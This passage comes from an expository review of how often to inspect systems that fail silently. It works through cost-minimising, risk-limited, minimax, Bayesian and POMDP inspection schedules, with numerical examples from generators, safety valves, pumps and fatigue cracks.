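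Lasting damage is worse because it builds up with each test. If every test wears the equipment a little, or leaves a defect that later tests can't find, the only way to reduce the harm is to test less often. Kaio and Osaki mention a model by Wattanapanom and Shaw in which each inspection makes the system deteriorate. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) similarly warns people who plan tests of safety systems that testing too often makes human error more likely.

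### Failures that show themselves later

Many failures are hidden only until symptoms appear, such as the puddle from a leak. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* (Sengupta, 1980) models a system that fails at a random time T and shows symptoms at T + S, where S is also random. A check between T and T + S finds the failure early. Otherwise, the symptoms reveal it. Sengupta found an iterative method for computing the cheapest schedule for a restricted class of failure densities.

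Suppose that in the 20-hour example, symptoms appear on average 20 hours after a failure, with the same chance of appearing in each hour of waiting. The best checking interval then grows from 20 hours to about 34.

If they appear after only 10 hours on average, the best policy is never to check. A hidden failure is then present at most about 1 per cent of the time. Finding it saves another 10 hours of delay on average, worth 50, so a check is worth no more than 0.5 and costs 1. Checking breaks even when the mean is about 14 hours. An operator who ignores such a system until an alarm sounds is following the optimal policy if the alarm works, but an alarm that can fail silently needs checks of its own.

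### When harm needs a second event

Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, considers a generator that stands by in case the mains supply fails. A failed generator costs nothing until the power goes out. In the numerical examples, a check costs 3 dollars, a repair costs 30 dollars and takes 24 hours on average, and the power fails at random about six times a year. If the generator has a mean lifetime of 2,000 hours and its failure during a power cut costs 250 dollars, the best checking interval is 399 hours. If each check also makes the generator as good as new, the best interval is 369 hours. The length of the power cut has little effect on the best interval.

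The original cost model can include this second event, which engineers call a demand. If demands arrive at random at a rate δ and each demand on a failed system costs H, an undetected failure costs δH per hour on average, so δH replaces k. For the generator, it is about 17 cents per hour. The loss rate of 5 in the 20-hour example could represent demands that arrive once every 1,000 hours on average and, if the system has failed, each cause an accident costing 5,000.

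If the product is small enough, checking does not pay. Nakagawa shows that with a constant hazard rate and instant repairs, this happens when H is at most (1 + λ/δ) times the combined cost of a check and a repair. With the generator's figures, that limit is about $57.

Often nobody wants to put a price on H, because the accident would kill people. Planners then ask what proportion of the time the protection is missing. With a constant hazard rate and perfect checks, the probability that the system has failed is zero just after a check and about λτ just before the next. The average over the interval is

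U = (1/τ)∫(1 − e^(−λt))dt ≈ λτ/2

with the integral running from 0 to τ. Reliability engineers call U the average unavailability. The approximation is good when λτ is small and repairs are quick. If demands arrive independently of the checks, U is also the chance that a demand finds the system dead. With λ = 0.001 per hour and a check every 20 hours, U is 1 per cent, and one demand a year leads to one accident per century on average.

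The power cut and the generator failure may not be independent. A storm that cuts the power may also flood the generator, and then the chance of a dead generator during a power cut is higher than U.

Two engineering traditions use this formula to set checking intervals. One is reliability-centred maintenance, a planning method developed in the airline industry. Its failure-finding tasks are checks on equipment whose failure the crew would not notice in normal work. A maintenance manual by NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, lists ejection seats and fire detectors as examples, and calls for planners to describe the effect of such a failure as if the demand had already occurred. Where a double failure would endanger nobody, a common goal is 95 per cent availability. Setting λτ/2 to 5 per cent gives an interval of one tenth of the mean time between failures.

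The NAVAIR manual warns that this mean can look longer than it is, because nobody notices the failures of a dormant item until someone activates it. A planner who uses the records without correcting for this will choose too long an interval.

The other tradition is functional safety, which deals with automatic protection such as emergency shutdown valves. In this field, the check is called a "proof test" and U is the average probability of failure on demand. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, takes λτ/2 from IEC 61508, the general international standard. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) reproduces the standard's fuller version, which multiplies the failure rate by a channel's mean down time. The calculation is compulsory in the process industry. *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, a guide from the consultancy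 Risknowlogy, quotes a clause of the related standard IEC 61511 that bases the frequency of proof tests on this calculation.

HSE restricts the formula to systems with no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands per proof test. When demands come much more often than tests, a failure usually leads to an accident at the next demand, before a test can find it. The accident rate then approaches λ, and proof tests do little to lower it. For the same reason, the formula does not fit the flight simulation, where a gauge goes abnormal 16 times in ten minutes, so a broken automatic controller would face a demand almost at once.

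The second event can also be another hidden failure. If two independent devices guard against the same danger and the checker tests both at the same time, the probability that both have failed averages (λτ)²/3. With λτ at 0.02, as above, that is about 0.013 per cent, against 1 per cent for a single device. In practice, some failures hit both devices at once, and the IEC formulas have a separate term for them. If one failure in 20 hits both, these shared failures add about 0.05 percentage points to the probability, nearly four times as much as the independent failures contribute.

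### Tests that never find some failures

A proof test that finds "90 per cent of failures" might find any given failure nine times out of ten, as in Kaio and Osaki's model, or it might always find nine kinds of failure out of ten and never find the tenth. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) calls the second sort of test partial. Only a more thorough test or a real demand will reveal the failures it misses, which *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) treats as a separate class.

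Let θ be the share of failures that the test can find, and L the lifetime of the equipment. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a manufacturer's paper, gives the average unavailability as

U ≈ θλτ/2 + (1 − θ)λL/2

For example, a device might fail once in 100,000 hours on average, be tested every 2,000 hours and have a service life of ten years. With a perfect test, U would be 1 per cent. If each test has a random one-in-ten chance of missing a failure, U rises to 1.2 per cent, and testing about every 1,640 hours brings it back to 1 per cent. If instead one failure in ten is of a kind the test can never detect, U is more than 5 per cent. Those undetectable failures account for over 4 percentage points, so even an hourly test would miss the 1 per cent target.

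When an operator has missed a failure, an investigator who recommends more frequent checks assumes that the check could have found it.

### Lowest cost or a limit on risk

Nakagawa poses two separate problems for the standby generator. One is to find the interval with the lowest expected cost. The other is to find the longest interval that keeps the chance of a dead generator during a power cut below a limit U*. That interval is about 2U*/λ, which doesn't depend on the cost of a check or the loss rate.

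The two rules can give the same interval. At λ = 0.001 per hour, a limit of 1 per cent and the cost rule with c = 1 and k = 5 both give 20 hours. But the interval under the limit grows in proportion to reliability, while the cost-minimising interval grows with its square root. For a system 100 times more reliable, the limit gives 2,000 hours and the cost rule gives 200 hours.

| | Original system, either rule | More reliable system, cost rule | More reliable system, 1% limit |
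|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour (λ) | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Checking interval (hours) | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Mean detection delay (hours) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average unavailability | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Cost of checks per 1,000 hours | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of delay per 1,000 hours | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Total cost per 1,000 hours | 100 | 10 | 50.5 |

With the better system, a checker who follows the cost rule checks less often and also reduces unavailability. A checker who waits as long as the limit allows only checks less often, so the public is no safer than before. At the given prices, waiting that long costs five times as much as necessary.

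The order reverses on an unreliable system, where the 1 per cent limit is the stricter rule. If the system fails once in ten hours on average, the cost rule sets checks about two hours apart, and the system spends nearly a tenth of the time in undetected failure. The 1 per cent limit requires a check every 12 minutes, at about five times the cost.

The cost rule also allows the checker's effort to be traded against harm to other people, at the rate implied by c and k. A limit on unavailability rules that out, but somebody still has to choose the limit, and a sensible choice depends on how often demands come. With an unavailability of 1 per cent, ten demands a year lead on average to one accident every ten years, while one demand a decade leads to one every thousand years.

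An owner can minimize cost while also limiting unavailability. *Availability Analysis of Standby Safety Installations in Nuclear Facilities via Renewal Theory* describes work by Vaurio, who looked for the cheapest test and maintenance intervals that keep unavailability below a threshold. In the simple model here, the answer is the cost-minimizing interval or the longest interval the limit allows, whichever is shorter. That is 200 hours for the very reliable system and 12 minutes for the unreliable one. The owner stays within the limit and still checks more often than it requires whenever that is worth the money.

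Someone who checks the very reliable system every 1,000 hours waits five times as long as the cost rule recommends and incurs 2.6 times the minimum cost, which is complacent by any reasonable margin. Under the 1 per cent limit, the same person checks twice as often as necessary and counts as a sceptic. Both verdicts rest on the same hazard rate, costs and record of checks, so an investigator who chooses the criterion after an accident can reach either one.

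## What can be prescribed when the failure rate is unknown?

All the intervals so far require an estimate of the hazard rate, λ. There may be no good estimate for a new system, or for an old one that has never failed. A modest error in λ does little harm, but a checker who can't tell whether a system fails once in 1,000 hours or once in 100,000 doesn't know whether to check it every 20 hours or every 200.

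Inspection theory offers two approaches. A minimax checker chooses the schedule whose worst possible expected cost is lowest. A Bayesian checker starts with a probability distribution over hazard rates and updates it as the system keeps working. With c = 1 and k = 5, as in the 20-hour example, both can start with an interval of about 20 hours. After that, the minimax checker's intervals keep getting shorter, while the Bayesian checker's keep getting longer.

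### Preparing for the worst moment

Derman (1961) solved the minimax problem for a checker who knows nothing about the system's lifetime. *Minimax Inspection Strategies for Single Unit Systems* (Beichelt, 1981) restates and extends the result. The checker is responsible for the system for a fixed period L and makes a last check at the end.

Any lifetime distribution is possible, so the worst is one that puts all its probability on the moment when failure costs the most. Within each interval, that moment is just after a check, because the failure then goes undetected for the whole interval. If the system fails just after the jth check, the total cost is (j + 1)c plus k times the length of the next interval. The best schedule makes this cost the same for every j, because if one interval gave a higher cost than the others, the checker could lower the maximum by shortening it slightly and lengthening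 the others. Each additional check adds c to the cost, so each interval must be c/k shorter than the one before.

The intervals must also add up to L, which fixes the time of the jth check:

xⱼ = jL/(N + 1) + (c/2k) · j(N + 1 − j)

Here N, the number of checks before the last one, is the largest whole number for which N(N + 1) is less than 2kL/c.

For a period of 1,000 hours, N is 99, and the intervals shrink from 19.9 hours to six minutes. The same schedule was optimal for a lifetime equally likely to end at any moment in the first 1,000 hours. The highest possible cost is 100.5.

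The schedule depends heavily on L. Its first interval is close to √(2cL/k), which is the square-root rule with L in place of the mean lifetime. If L is 4,000 hours instead of 1,000, the first interval doubles to 39.9 hours. If the period has no end, the problem has no solution, because a system could outlast any number of checks before failing, so every schedule has an unlimited worst-case cost. A minimax checker therefore has to set an end date for the job instead of estimating the failure rate, and the choice of date can affect the schedule as much as the rate would have.

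### Keller's version

Derman's worst case is a failure that always occurs just after a check. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also contains a minimax solution, based on the inspection density n(t), which counts a failure as lasting half an interval on average. Write x(t) for the number of checks up to time t. A failure at t then costs

c·x(t) + k/(2n(t))

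The derivation again makes this cost equal at all times. Call the common value M. Since n(t) is the rate at which x(t) grows, setting the cost equal to M gives a differential equation for x, and its solution with the smallest possible M is

n(t) = ½√(k/(c(L − t))), with M = √(ckL)

No other density has a lower maximum cost. If the cost never exceeds M, then (M − cx)n is at least k/2 at every moment. Integrating from 0 to L gives Mx(L) − cx(L)²/2 ≥ kL/2. The left side is at most M²/(2c) for any number of checks, so M must be at least √(ckL).

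Over 1,000 hours, the first interval is now about 28 hours, the checker makes about 71 checks, and the worst-case cost is 70.7. The improvement on Derman's 100.5 comes entirely from the assumption about delay. A checker can make that assumption roughly true by shifting the whole schedule by a random amount, so that no moment of failure reliably falls just after a check. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* treats a fixed number of checks as a game between an inspector and an opponent who cannot see the schedule, and finds the best way to randomise. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) extends Keller's approach to checks that take time or can give wrong results.

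Keller's minimax density rises without limit as the end of the period approaches, although the total number of checks stays finite. Viscolani (1991), in *A note on checking schedules with finite horizon*, found similar behaviour when the lifetime distribution is known. Two textbooks had ended Keller's original problem at a fixed date and counted the cost of checks only for systems that failed before it. Checks just before that date then add almost nothing to the cost, so strictly speaking no optimal schedule exists. Capping the number of checks can restore one. In Viscolani's example, with a period of 10 time units, λ = 0.03, c = 10 and k = 15, an optimal schedule exists with a cap of five checks but not with a cap of about 5.5 or more. Derman's model avoids the problem by also counting the cost of every check on a system that survives.

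### The price of caution

If the system turns out to be reliable, a minimax checker will have made many unnecessary checks. Over a period L, Derman's schedule requires about 2/√(λL) times as many checks as the square-root rule would for someone who knew λ, where λL is roughly the expected number of failures in the period.

For a system that fails once in 1,000 hours, a minimax checker with a 1,000-hour period plans 100 checks instead of 50. For one that fails once in 100,000 hours, the checker still plans 100, although five would be enough, and the expected cost is about 100 instead of 10. The checker never relaxes the schedule during the period, because a clean record does not rule out a failure in the next minute.

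In a result of Beichelt's, planning for the worst case leads to a policy that few owners would follow. Suppose that the checker replaces every failed system indefinitely and tries to minimise the long-run cost per hour, and that the loss from a failure is proportional to its length. If the lifetime is completely unknown, the minimax policy is never to check or replace anything. In the worst case, each new system fails as soon as the checker installs it, so the money spent on finding the failure and replacing the system is wasted.

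A little knowledge makes the minimax approach much more reasonable. Suppose the checker knows the mean lifetime μ and nothing else. With equal intervals τ, the expected number of checks is at most μ/τ + 1 and no failure lasts longer than τ, so the expected cost is at most

c(μ/τ + 1) + kτ

This limit is lowest at τ = √(cμ/k), which does not depend on the period L. Beichelt proves that no schedule with unequal intervals has a lower worst case. With a mean lifetime of 1,000 hours, the interval is 14 hours and the expected cost cannot exceed about 142. If the hazard rate is constant, the expected cost is about 107, or 6 per cent above the minimum for a checker who knew the rate was constant.

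Other papers assume different partial knowledge of the lifetime distribution. *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information* (Roeloffs, 1963) assumes that the checker knows one percentile, for example the age by which a tenth of such systems have failed. *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known* (Kander and Raviv, 1974) also assumes that the failure rate rises with age. A checker may be able to get a percentile from the maker's tests long before anyone knows the mean, since the mean depends on how long the most durable units last.

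### Learning from a clean record

A Bayesian checker can use a record with no failures. Suppose the hazard rate λ is constant but unknown, and the checker's prior for it is a gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b*. The density is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ), and the mean is *a*/*b*. This prior is roughly equivalent to having observed *a* failures in *b* hours.

The probability of surviving t hours at a given λ is e^(−λt). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this factor, so after t hours without a failure the checker has a gamma distribution with the same shape a and a rate of b + t. The mean hazard rate is now

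a/(b + t)

The checker has learned that the machine is probably not one of the unreliable ones, even though the machine itself hasn't improved, because an unreliable one would probably have failed by now.

Before the first failure, all the checker can learn from a perfect check is that the system still works. The checker can therefore write out the whole schedule at time zero, with the effect of future good news already included. This turns the problem back into that of Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, with a single lifetime distribution averaged over all values of λ:

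F(t) = 1 − (b/(b + t))ᵃ

Its hazard rate is a/(b + t), which falls with time. That breaks the PF2 condition, so their trial-and-error method no longer works as written. The inspection density does not need the condition, and gives an interval at time t of about

√(2c(b + t)/(ka))

With a = 1 and b = 1,000 hours, and again c = 1 and k = 5, the mean hazard rate starts at 0.001 per hour and the interval at 20 hours. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the mean hazard rate has fallen to 0.00025 per hour and the interval has grown to 40 hours. Each interval is about c/k, or 12 minutes, longer than the one before, which is the reverse of the minimax pattern. The Bayesian schedule covers the 3,000 hours in 100 checks, while Derman's schedule uses 100 checks to cover a 1,000-hour period and ends with intervals of a few minutes.

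Never lengthening the interval would be a serious mistake under this prior. The prior gives enough weight to extremely reliable systems that the mean lifetime is infinite, so with equal intervals the expected number of checks before the first failure is also infinite. The lengthening schedule requires about 100 checks on average and has an expected total cost of about 200.

Checking less and less can be a rational response to finding nothing. An investigator who knew that λ was 0.001 per hour would see someone checking every 40 hours when the optimum was 20, at a quarter more than the minimum cost, and might well call that person complacent. But the checker did not know λ, and about 5 per cent of systems with that failure rate last 3,000 hours. Someone monitoring one of them will check less often because the evidence, though real, happens to be misleading. A benchmark for how well a person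 checks should use what that person could have known at the time.

The first failure shortens the interval again. If it comes at about 3,000 hours and repair restores the system to its original condition, the gamma distribution has a shape of 2 and a rate of 4,000. The mean hazard rate doubles to 0.0005, and the best interval falls from 40 hours to about 28. It stays above the original 20 because one failure in 3,000 hours is fewer than the checker expected under the prior. This simple update requires knowing fairly accurately when the failure happened. More frequent checks date the failure more precisely, so when failures are repaired and work continues, checks also provide some useful information about λ.

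Researchers have applied Bayesian learning to several related problems. *Bayesian inspection model for the production process subject to a random failure* estimates a production line's unknown failure rate while setting how often to inspect, how to search for more defective items and when to stop searching. *Optimal data pooling for shared learning in maintenance operations* (2023) uses a gamma prior for components that share one unknown rate, so that each system's record helps estimate the rate for the others.

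### How much a clean record is worth

The 40-hour interval depends on the prior. Many gamma distributions have a mean of 0.001, and they differ in how readily the checker revises the estimated failure rate given new evidence.

| Prior (shape a, rate b) | Interval at start | After 1,000 failure-free hours | After 3,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 10,000 | 20 hours | 21 hours | 23 hours | 28 hours |
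| a = 1, b = 1,000 | 20 hours | 28 hours | 40 hours | 66 hours |
| a = 0.1, b = 100 | 20 hours | 66 hours | 111 hours | 201 hours |

All three checkers have the same costs, first estimate and record, yet after 3,000 hours one checks nearly five times as often as another. If the true λ is 0.001, the 111-hour interval has almost three times the minimum cost. An investigator who chooses the prior after the event can defend almost any of these intervals. The prior therefore has to come from another source, such as records of similar equipment, and preferably be set before the checking starts.

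More elaborate statistical methods do not solve the problem. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026) notes that when only a few failures are on record, Bayesian interval estimates may be sensitive to the prior. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, relies less on analytic approximations but can be unstable with sparse data. Maintenance recommendations may therefore still vary substantially.

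More can be prescribed with data from many similar devices. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026) simulates 150 defibrillators. Inspectors check each device once, at an age of two, four or six months (50 devices at each age), and learn only whether it has failed. The owner must then choose a replacement age, given that a planned replacement costs 300 and one after failure costs 1,200. The simulation covers 150 runs with four lifetime distributions and uses the Weibull family as a benchmark.

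If a tenth of the devices have failed by some age, the share observed in a sample of 50 is typically off by about four percentage points, or 40 per cent of the true value. But an error of 40 per cent in a constant failure rate raises the cost of an inspection schedule by only about 1 to 3 per cent, because the best checking interval depends on the square root of λ. Failure rates at later ages are harder to estimate, because lifetimes in the simulation run to 12 months and no inspection comes after six. The method fills this gap partly by assuming that the failure rate rises with age, which excludes a population where a few devices are defective from the start and the rest are very durable.

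The gamma calculation makes the opposite assumption, that each system's hazard rate stays constant. Suppose instead that the rate is proportional to age, but the checker doesn't know how steeply it rises. The checker's best first guess is that it reaches 0.001 per hour at 1,000 hours. With a gamma prior of shape 1 on the steepness, the best interval is about 41 hours at an age of 250 hours, 24 at 1,400 and 27 at 3,000. Ageing shortens the interval and a record without failures lengthens it, and between 1,400 and 3,000 hours the two effects nearly cancel. If the first guess is correct, a checker who wrongly assumes a constant rate (a = 1, b = 1,000) will check every 35 hours at an age of 2,000 hours, when the right interval is 14.

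*Robust Control of Partially Observable Failing Systems* (Kim, 2016) combines the Bayesian and minimax approaches. The decision maker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule but allows that the updated beliefs may be wrong, and looks for a maintenance policy that works well even if the model is flawed.

The update to a/(b + t) also assumes that no failures occurred during the t hours. This is reasonable for a seized pump, which stays seized until a check finds it. It is unreasonable for failures that the check cannot detect, since even a thousand good readings give no information about how often they occur. It is also unreasonable for failures that disappear between checks. Less frequent checks miss more of these failures, so a checker who takes the record at face value will underestimate the failure rate and see even less reason to check.

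## When should a check depend on what the operator has just seen?

Nearly all the schedules so far could be written out in advance, because the operator in those models learns nothing between checks. Real operators may hear a pump start to rattle, or a colleague may mention that the pressure looked odd that morning. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) combines such clues with the time since the last check to give a rule for how much sooner to look.

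### The inspection problem as a POMDP

A POMDP describes someone who must act repeatedly on a system without seeing its state. In the simplest inspection problem, the hidden state is either "working" or "failed", and once an hour the checker can leave the system alone, check it, or repair it without checking. The checker observes the results of checks and any clues that arrive between them. A check costs c, each hour of failure costs k, and a repair costs R.

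"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Here a working system fails in the next hour with probability λ, however long it has been running, and a failed system stays failed until someone repairs it.

A checker with three actions and two possible observations an hour could have any of about 60 million histories after ten hours. The checker doesn't need to remember which. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020) explain in *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* that the belief contains everything in the history that matters for the next decision. With two states, the belief is a single number p, the probability that the system has failed.

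When an hour passes without news, the belief rises to

p⁺ = p + (1 − p)λ

When a clue arrives, Bayes' rule changes it to

p′ = ℓp/(ℓp + 1 − p)

where ℓ, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the clue if the system has failed divided by its probability if the system works. A rattle that is ten times as common in failed pumps has ℓ = 10. A fallible check is simply a clue that costs money.

To choose an action, the checker needs to know where each one leads. Let V(p) be the lowest expected cost from now on, starting from belief p, and let the discount factor γ, just below 1, be the weight on costs an hour later. If checks are perfect and there are no clues, V satisfies the Bellman equation, in which V(p) is the smallest of three quantities:

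- leave: kp + γV(p⁺)
- check: c + kp + γ[pV(1) + (1 − p)V(λ)]
- repair: R + γV(λ)

Each line adds this hour's expected cost to the discounted cost of continuing from the next belief. After a check, that belief is 1 if the system had failed and λ if it was working, because it may have failed since the check. If clues can arrive, V(p⁺) becomes an average of V over the beliefs that the next clue, or its absence, could produce.

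V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer finds it by repetition. It starts with V = 0 everywhere and applies the three lines repeatedly, and each pass takes one more future hour into account.

### When the best rule is a threshold

The natural rule is to check whenever the belief reaches some level p*. *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration* (Ross, 1968) shows when this rule is right.

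The cost of a perfect check is linear in p, because the check finds a failure with probability p and a working system otherwise. If checking is best at two different beliefs, the minimum cost V equals the cost of checking at both. Between them, V is at least the cost of checking, because V is concave and so never falls below the straight line between two points on its graph. V is also at most the cost of checking, because checking is always an option. The two are therefore equal, and checking is best at every belief in between.

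In the original hidden-failure problem, a failure costs k an hour until a check ends it, even if the operator already knows about it. Checking is therefore best when failure is certain (p = 1). The values of p at which checking is best then form one unbroken range ending at 1, so the best rule is to check whenever p reaches a single threshold. This remains true if clues arrive between checks.

The rule gets more complicated when the checker can repair without inspecting first. In Ross's example, a factory process goes bad with probability 0.1 per period, and each item made while it is bad costs 4. Making and inspecting an item costs 6, and repairing the process costs 10. With eight periods left and almost no discounting, the best actions are as follows.

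| Belief that the process is bad | Best action |
|---|---|
| below 0.404 | leave |
| 0.404 to 0.489 | inspect |
| 0.489 to 0.521 | leave |
| above 0.521 | repair |

The second "leave" range makes sense because, at a belief of 0.5, the factory is close to repairing the process anyway, so an inspection is hardly worth its price. One more uninspected item costs 2 on average, slightly less than the factory saves by putting off the repair for a period, so the best plan is to wait one period and then repair.

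From Ross's figures, a factory that took the next best action in this range would pay at most about 0.35 per cent more. If these boundaries held throughout, a factory that starts from a good inspection would never reach the odd range without a clue, because its belief would climb from 0.1 through 0.19, 0.27 and 0.34 to 0.41, where it inspects. The example still matters for the theory because it contradicts Girshick and Rubin's 1952 claim that three ranges always suffice, though Ross credits Taylor with the first counterexample, in 1965. The journal version, Ross (1971), also presents the lack of this simple form as one of its results.

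Ross also found conditions under which the factory should never inspect. With the other numbers unchanged, this is the case when an inspection costs 8.5 or more. The factory should then run the process until the belief is high enough and repair it without inspecting it first.

The straight-line argument requires perfect checks. If checks can be wrong, the cost of checking is no longer a straight line, and the range in which to check may have gaps. *A Markov Quality Control Process Subject to Partial Observation* allows errors in both clues and inspections and gives conditions on the quality of the clues and inspections under which simple rules are still best.

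When a machine has several grades of wear, the operator's belief about its condition is a list of probabilities, and it is not always obvious which of two beliefs is worse. For example, the usual ordering does not rank a machine that is certainly half worn against one that is equally likely to be new or broken. It counts one belief as worse than another only if the ratio of the first belief's probabilities to the second's keeps rising from each grade to the next worse one. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses this ordering to show that the best rule for replacing a machine can be a boundary curve through the space of beliefs instead of a single number. When the operator can also pay for inspections, *Markovian Deterioration with Uncertain Information* (1976) finds at most four regions of action, provided that the machine never improves by itself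 and that worse grades tend to lead to worse ones.

With two connected components, some pairs of actions may not even have a boundary curve between them. Zhang, Castro and Gamiz (2026), in *Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability*, study a machine with one visible component and one hidden one. They prove that boundaries separate several pairs of actions, but report none between doing nothing and replacing only the visible component.

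### When the POMDP returns a fixed interval

When the operator gets no clues, checks are perfect and the hazard rate is constant, the belief depends only on the time since the last check. If that check found the system working, the probability that it has failed t hours later is 1 − (1 − λ)ᵗ. A threshold on belief is then a threshold on time, so the POMDP gives the same fixed interval as reliability theory. In the 20-hour example (λ = 0.001, c = 1, k = 5), the threshold is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 0.0198.

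*Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022) explicitly solves a small maintenance problem of this kind, and the solution is a single number, the best time to wait before the next check. *A Note on Quality Control under Markovian Deterioration* similarly replaces dynamic programming in a two-state problem with a search over one variable.

If a perfect check reveals one of several grades of wear, the checker has to remember the grade last seen and the time since then. In *Near-Optimal Design for Fault-Tolerant Systems with Homogeneous Components under Incomplete Information*, Arabneydi and Aghdam (2020) apply this to ten processors, each of which fails with probability 0.02 per period. An inspection costs 1 and reveals how many have failed, and repairing all of them costs 60. Their approximation covers at most 100 periods after the last inspection, so it needs only 1,111 combinations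 of failures and elapsed time. Inspection and repair both become more attractive as the number of failures last seen or the time since inspection grows.

Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs*, study systems that the controller sees only when intervening. They prove that it is best to intervene once enough time has passed since the last observation and that, under a further condition on how the system evolves, the wait is never longer after a worse observation. Their intervention also restarts the system, so it is more like a replacement than an inspection. For pure inspections, Mine and Kawai (1982), in *An Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Policy of a Deteriorating System*, found that the best interval shortens as the system degrades. Two operators with identical machines may therefore be right to check at different intervals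 if one saw more wear at the last check.

Avrachenkov and colleagues assume that, on average, an unattended system never gets cheaper to run. A fault that clears by itself can break this assumption. An hour after a suspicious reading, the system may be more likely to be working than it was when the reading was taken, so the checker may have less reason to look.

For a two-state system with a constant hazard rate, then, a POMDP adds something only when the operator sees clues or the checks can be wrong. Errors alone may not change the best schedule much. In Kaio and Osaki's example, checks missed one failure in ten, and the best schedule still settled into a fixed interval after the first check. The decision is harder when a check that can raise false alarms indicates a failure, because the operator must then choose between an expensive repair and another check.

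### Clues that move the next check

Suppose the threshold in the 20-hour example stays at 0.0198 and the operator hears a noise that is ten times as likely from a failed pump as from a working one. If the noise comes three hours after a good check, it raises the belief that the pump has failed from 0.0030 to 0.029, so the operator should check at once, 17 hours early. If it comes after two hours, it raises the belief from 0.0020 to 0.0196, just below the threshold, and the belief passes the threshold within the next hour. If it comes after one hour, it moves the next check forward only to about hour 11.

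While beliefs are this small, the operator can account for a clue by multiplying the time on the clock by the clue's likelihood ratio. A noise with ℓ = 10 at hour 2 makes the clock read about 20. A weaker clue with ℓ = 1.5 at hour 10 makes it read 15, so the next check is due in five hours instead of ten. Reassuring evidence turns the clock back. If a reading at hour 10 is ten times as likely from a working pump as from a failed one, the clock reads 1, and the next check is not due until about hour 29.

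The operator held practically the same belief at each of these checks, even though the gaps between them were 3, 11 and 29 hours. An investigator who has only the times of the checks may conclude that the operator is erratic. To judge such an operator, the investigator also needs a record of what the operator saw and heard.

This calculation assumes that the operator did not expect the noise. An operator who expects such clues also learns from silence. Suppose that a working pump makes the noise once in 100 hours on average and a failed one once in ten. During a long silence, the operator's belief that the pump has failed levels off at about 1.1 per cent, because the pump has had more time to fail, but a failed pump would probably have made the noise by now. Checking a failed pump without waiting for the noise avoids about ten hours of failure, worth 50. A check that costs 1 is therefore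 worthwhile only if the belief is at least 2 per cent, which it never reaches during a silence.

The operator should check only after a noise, and only if the last check was at least about two hours ago. This rule costs about 0.06 per hour, against 0.10 for a check every 20 hours. About one check in 11 finds a failure, compared with one in 50 on the fixed schedule. But failures last about ten hours on average under either rule. Under the noise rule, about one in 26 gaps between checks is longer than 300 hours, which would look like gross neglect to someone who expected a check every 20 hours.

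An automatic alarm can have the same effect. Suppose an alarm immediately catches 90 per cent of failures and gives no false alarms. The rate of hidden failures then falls by a factor of ten, to 0.0001 per hour, and the square-root rule lengthens the interval from 20 hours to about 63. Failures that the alarm misses go undetected for about 32 hours on average instead of ten, but the average delay across all failures falls to about three hours.

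The threshold is also lower. After 63 hours at the lower rate, the belief that the system has failed is only 0.0063, less than a third of the old threshold of 0.0198. An operator who kept using the old threshold would check every 200 hours and incur costs about 74 per cent higher than necessary. A check that finds the system working is worth more on the safer system, because the belief takes longer to climb back afterwards. An operator therefore can't carry a rule such as "check when you are 2 per cent sure that it has failed" from one system to another.

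Sensors can provide evidence of a machine's condition continuously. Hofmann and Tashman (2020), in *Hidden Markov Models and their Application for Predicting Failure Events*, use each new reading to update an estimate of that condition. Their model also estimates which of several typical paths of deterioration the machine is on. For one pump, it assigned a fairly high probability to one path after about 50 observations, when the pump had used up only a third of its life.

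### How much the extra calculation saves

Engineers have long had to choose between following a fixed schedule and responding to signals. *Warnings of Malfunction*, for example, studies maintenance at fixed intervals and maintenance in response to signals from the production process. A full POMDP can combine the two, and several studies have measured the benefit of doing so.

*Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (Morato, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2020) models a steel component with a growing fatigue crack. The component has to last 30 years and fails if the crack exceeds 20 millimetres. An inspection detects a one-millimetre crack about 12 per cent of the time and an eight-millimetre crack about 63 per cent of the time. The POMDP has 930 states, one for each combination of 30 crack-size classes and 31 deterioration rates. Tracking the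 calendar year raises the number to 14,880.

Morato and colleagues compared the POMDP with two simpler rules, one with inspections at equal intervals and the other with an inspection just before the yearly probability of failure passes a fixed level. They chose the best interval and level for each set of costs. Both rules call for a repair as soon as an inspection detects a crack. The percentages give each rule's extra cost over the POMDP.

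| Cost of inspection, repair, failure | POMDP | Best equal interval | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 100, 10,000 | 58.35 | 69.17 (+18%) | 65.62 (+12%) |
| 1, 50, 1,000 | 12.45 | 17.06 (+37%) | 16.69 (+34%) |
| 1, 10, 100 | 2.25 | 2.25 (0%) | 2.25 (0%) |

In the last row, failure costs so little relative to repair that none of the three methods schedules any inspections. The largest gap is in the second row, where a repair costs as much as 50 inspections. There the POMDP policy often inspects again after detecting a crack, and it may skip the repair if the second inspection finds nothing.

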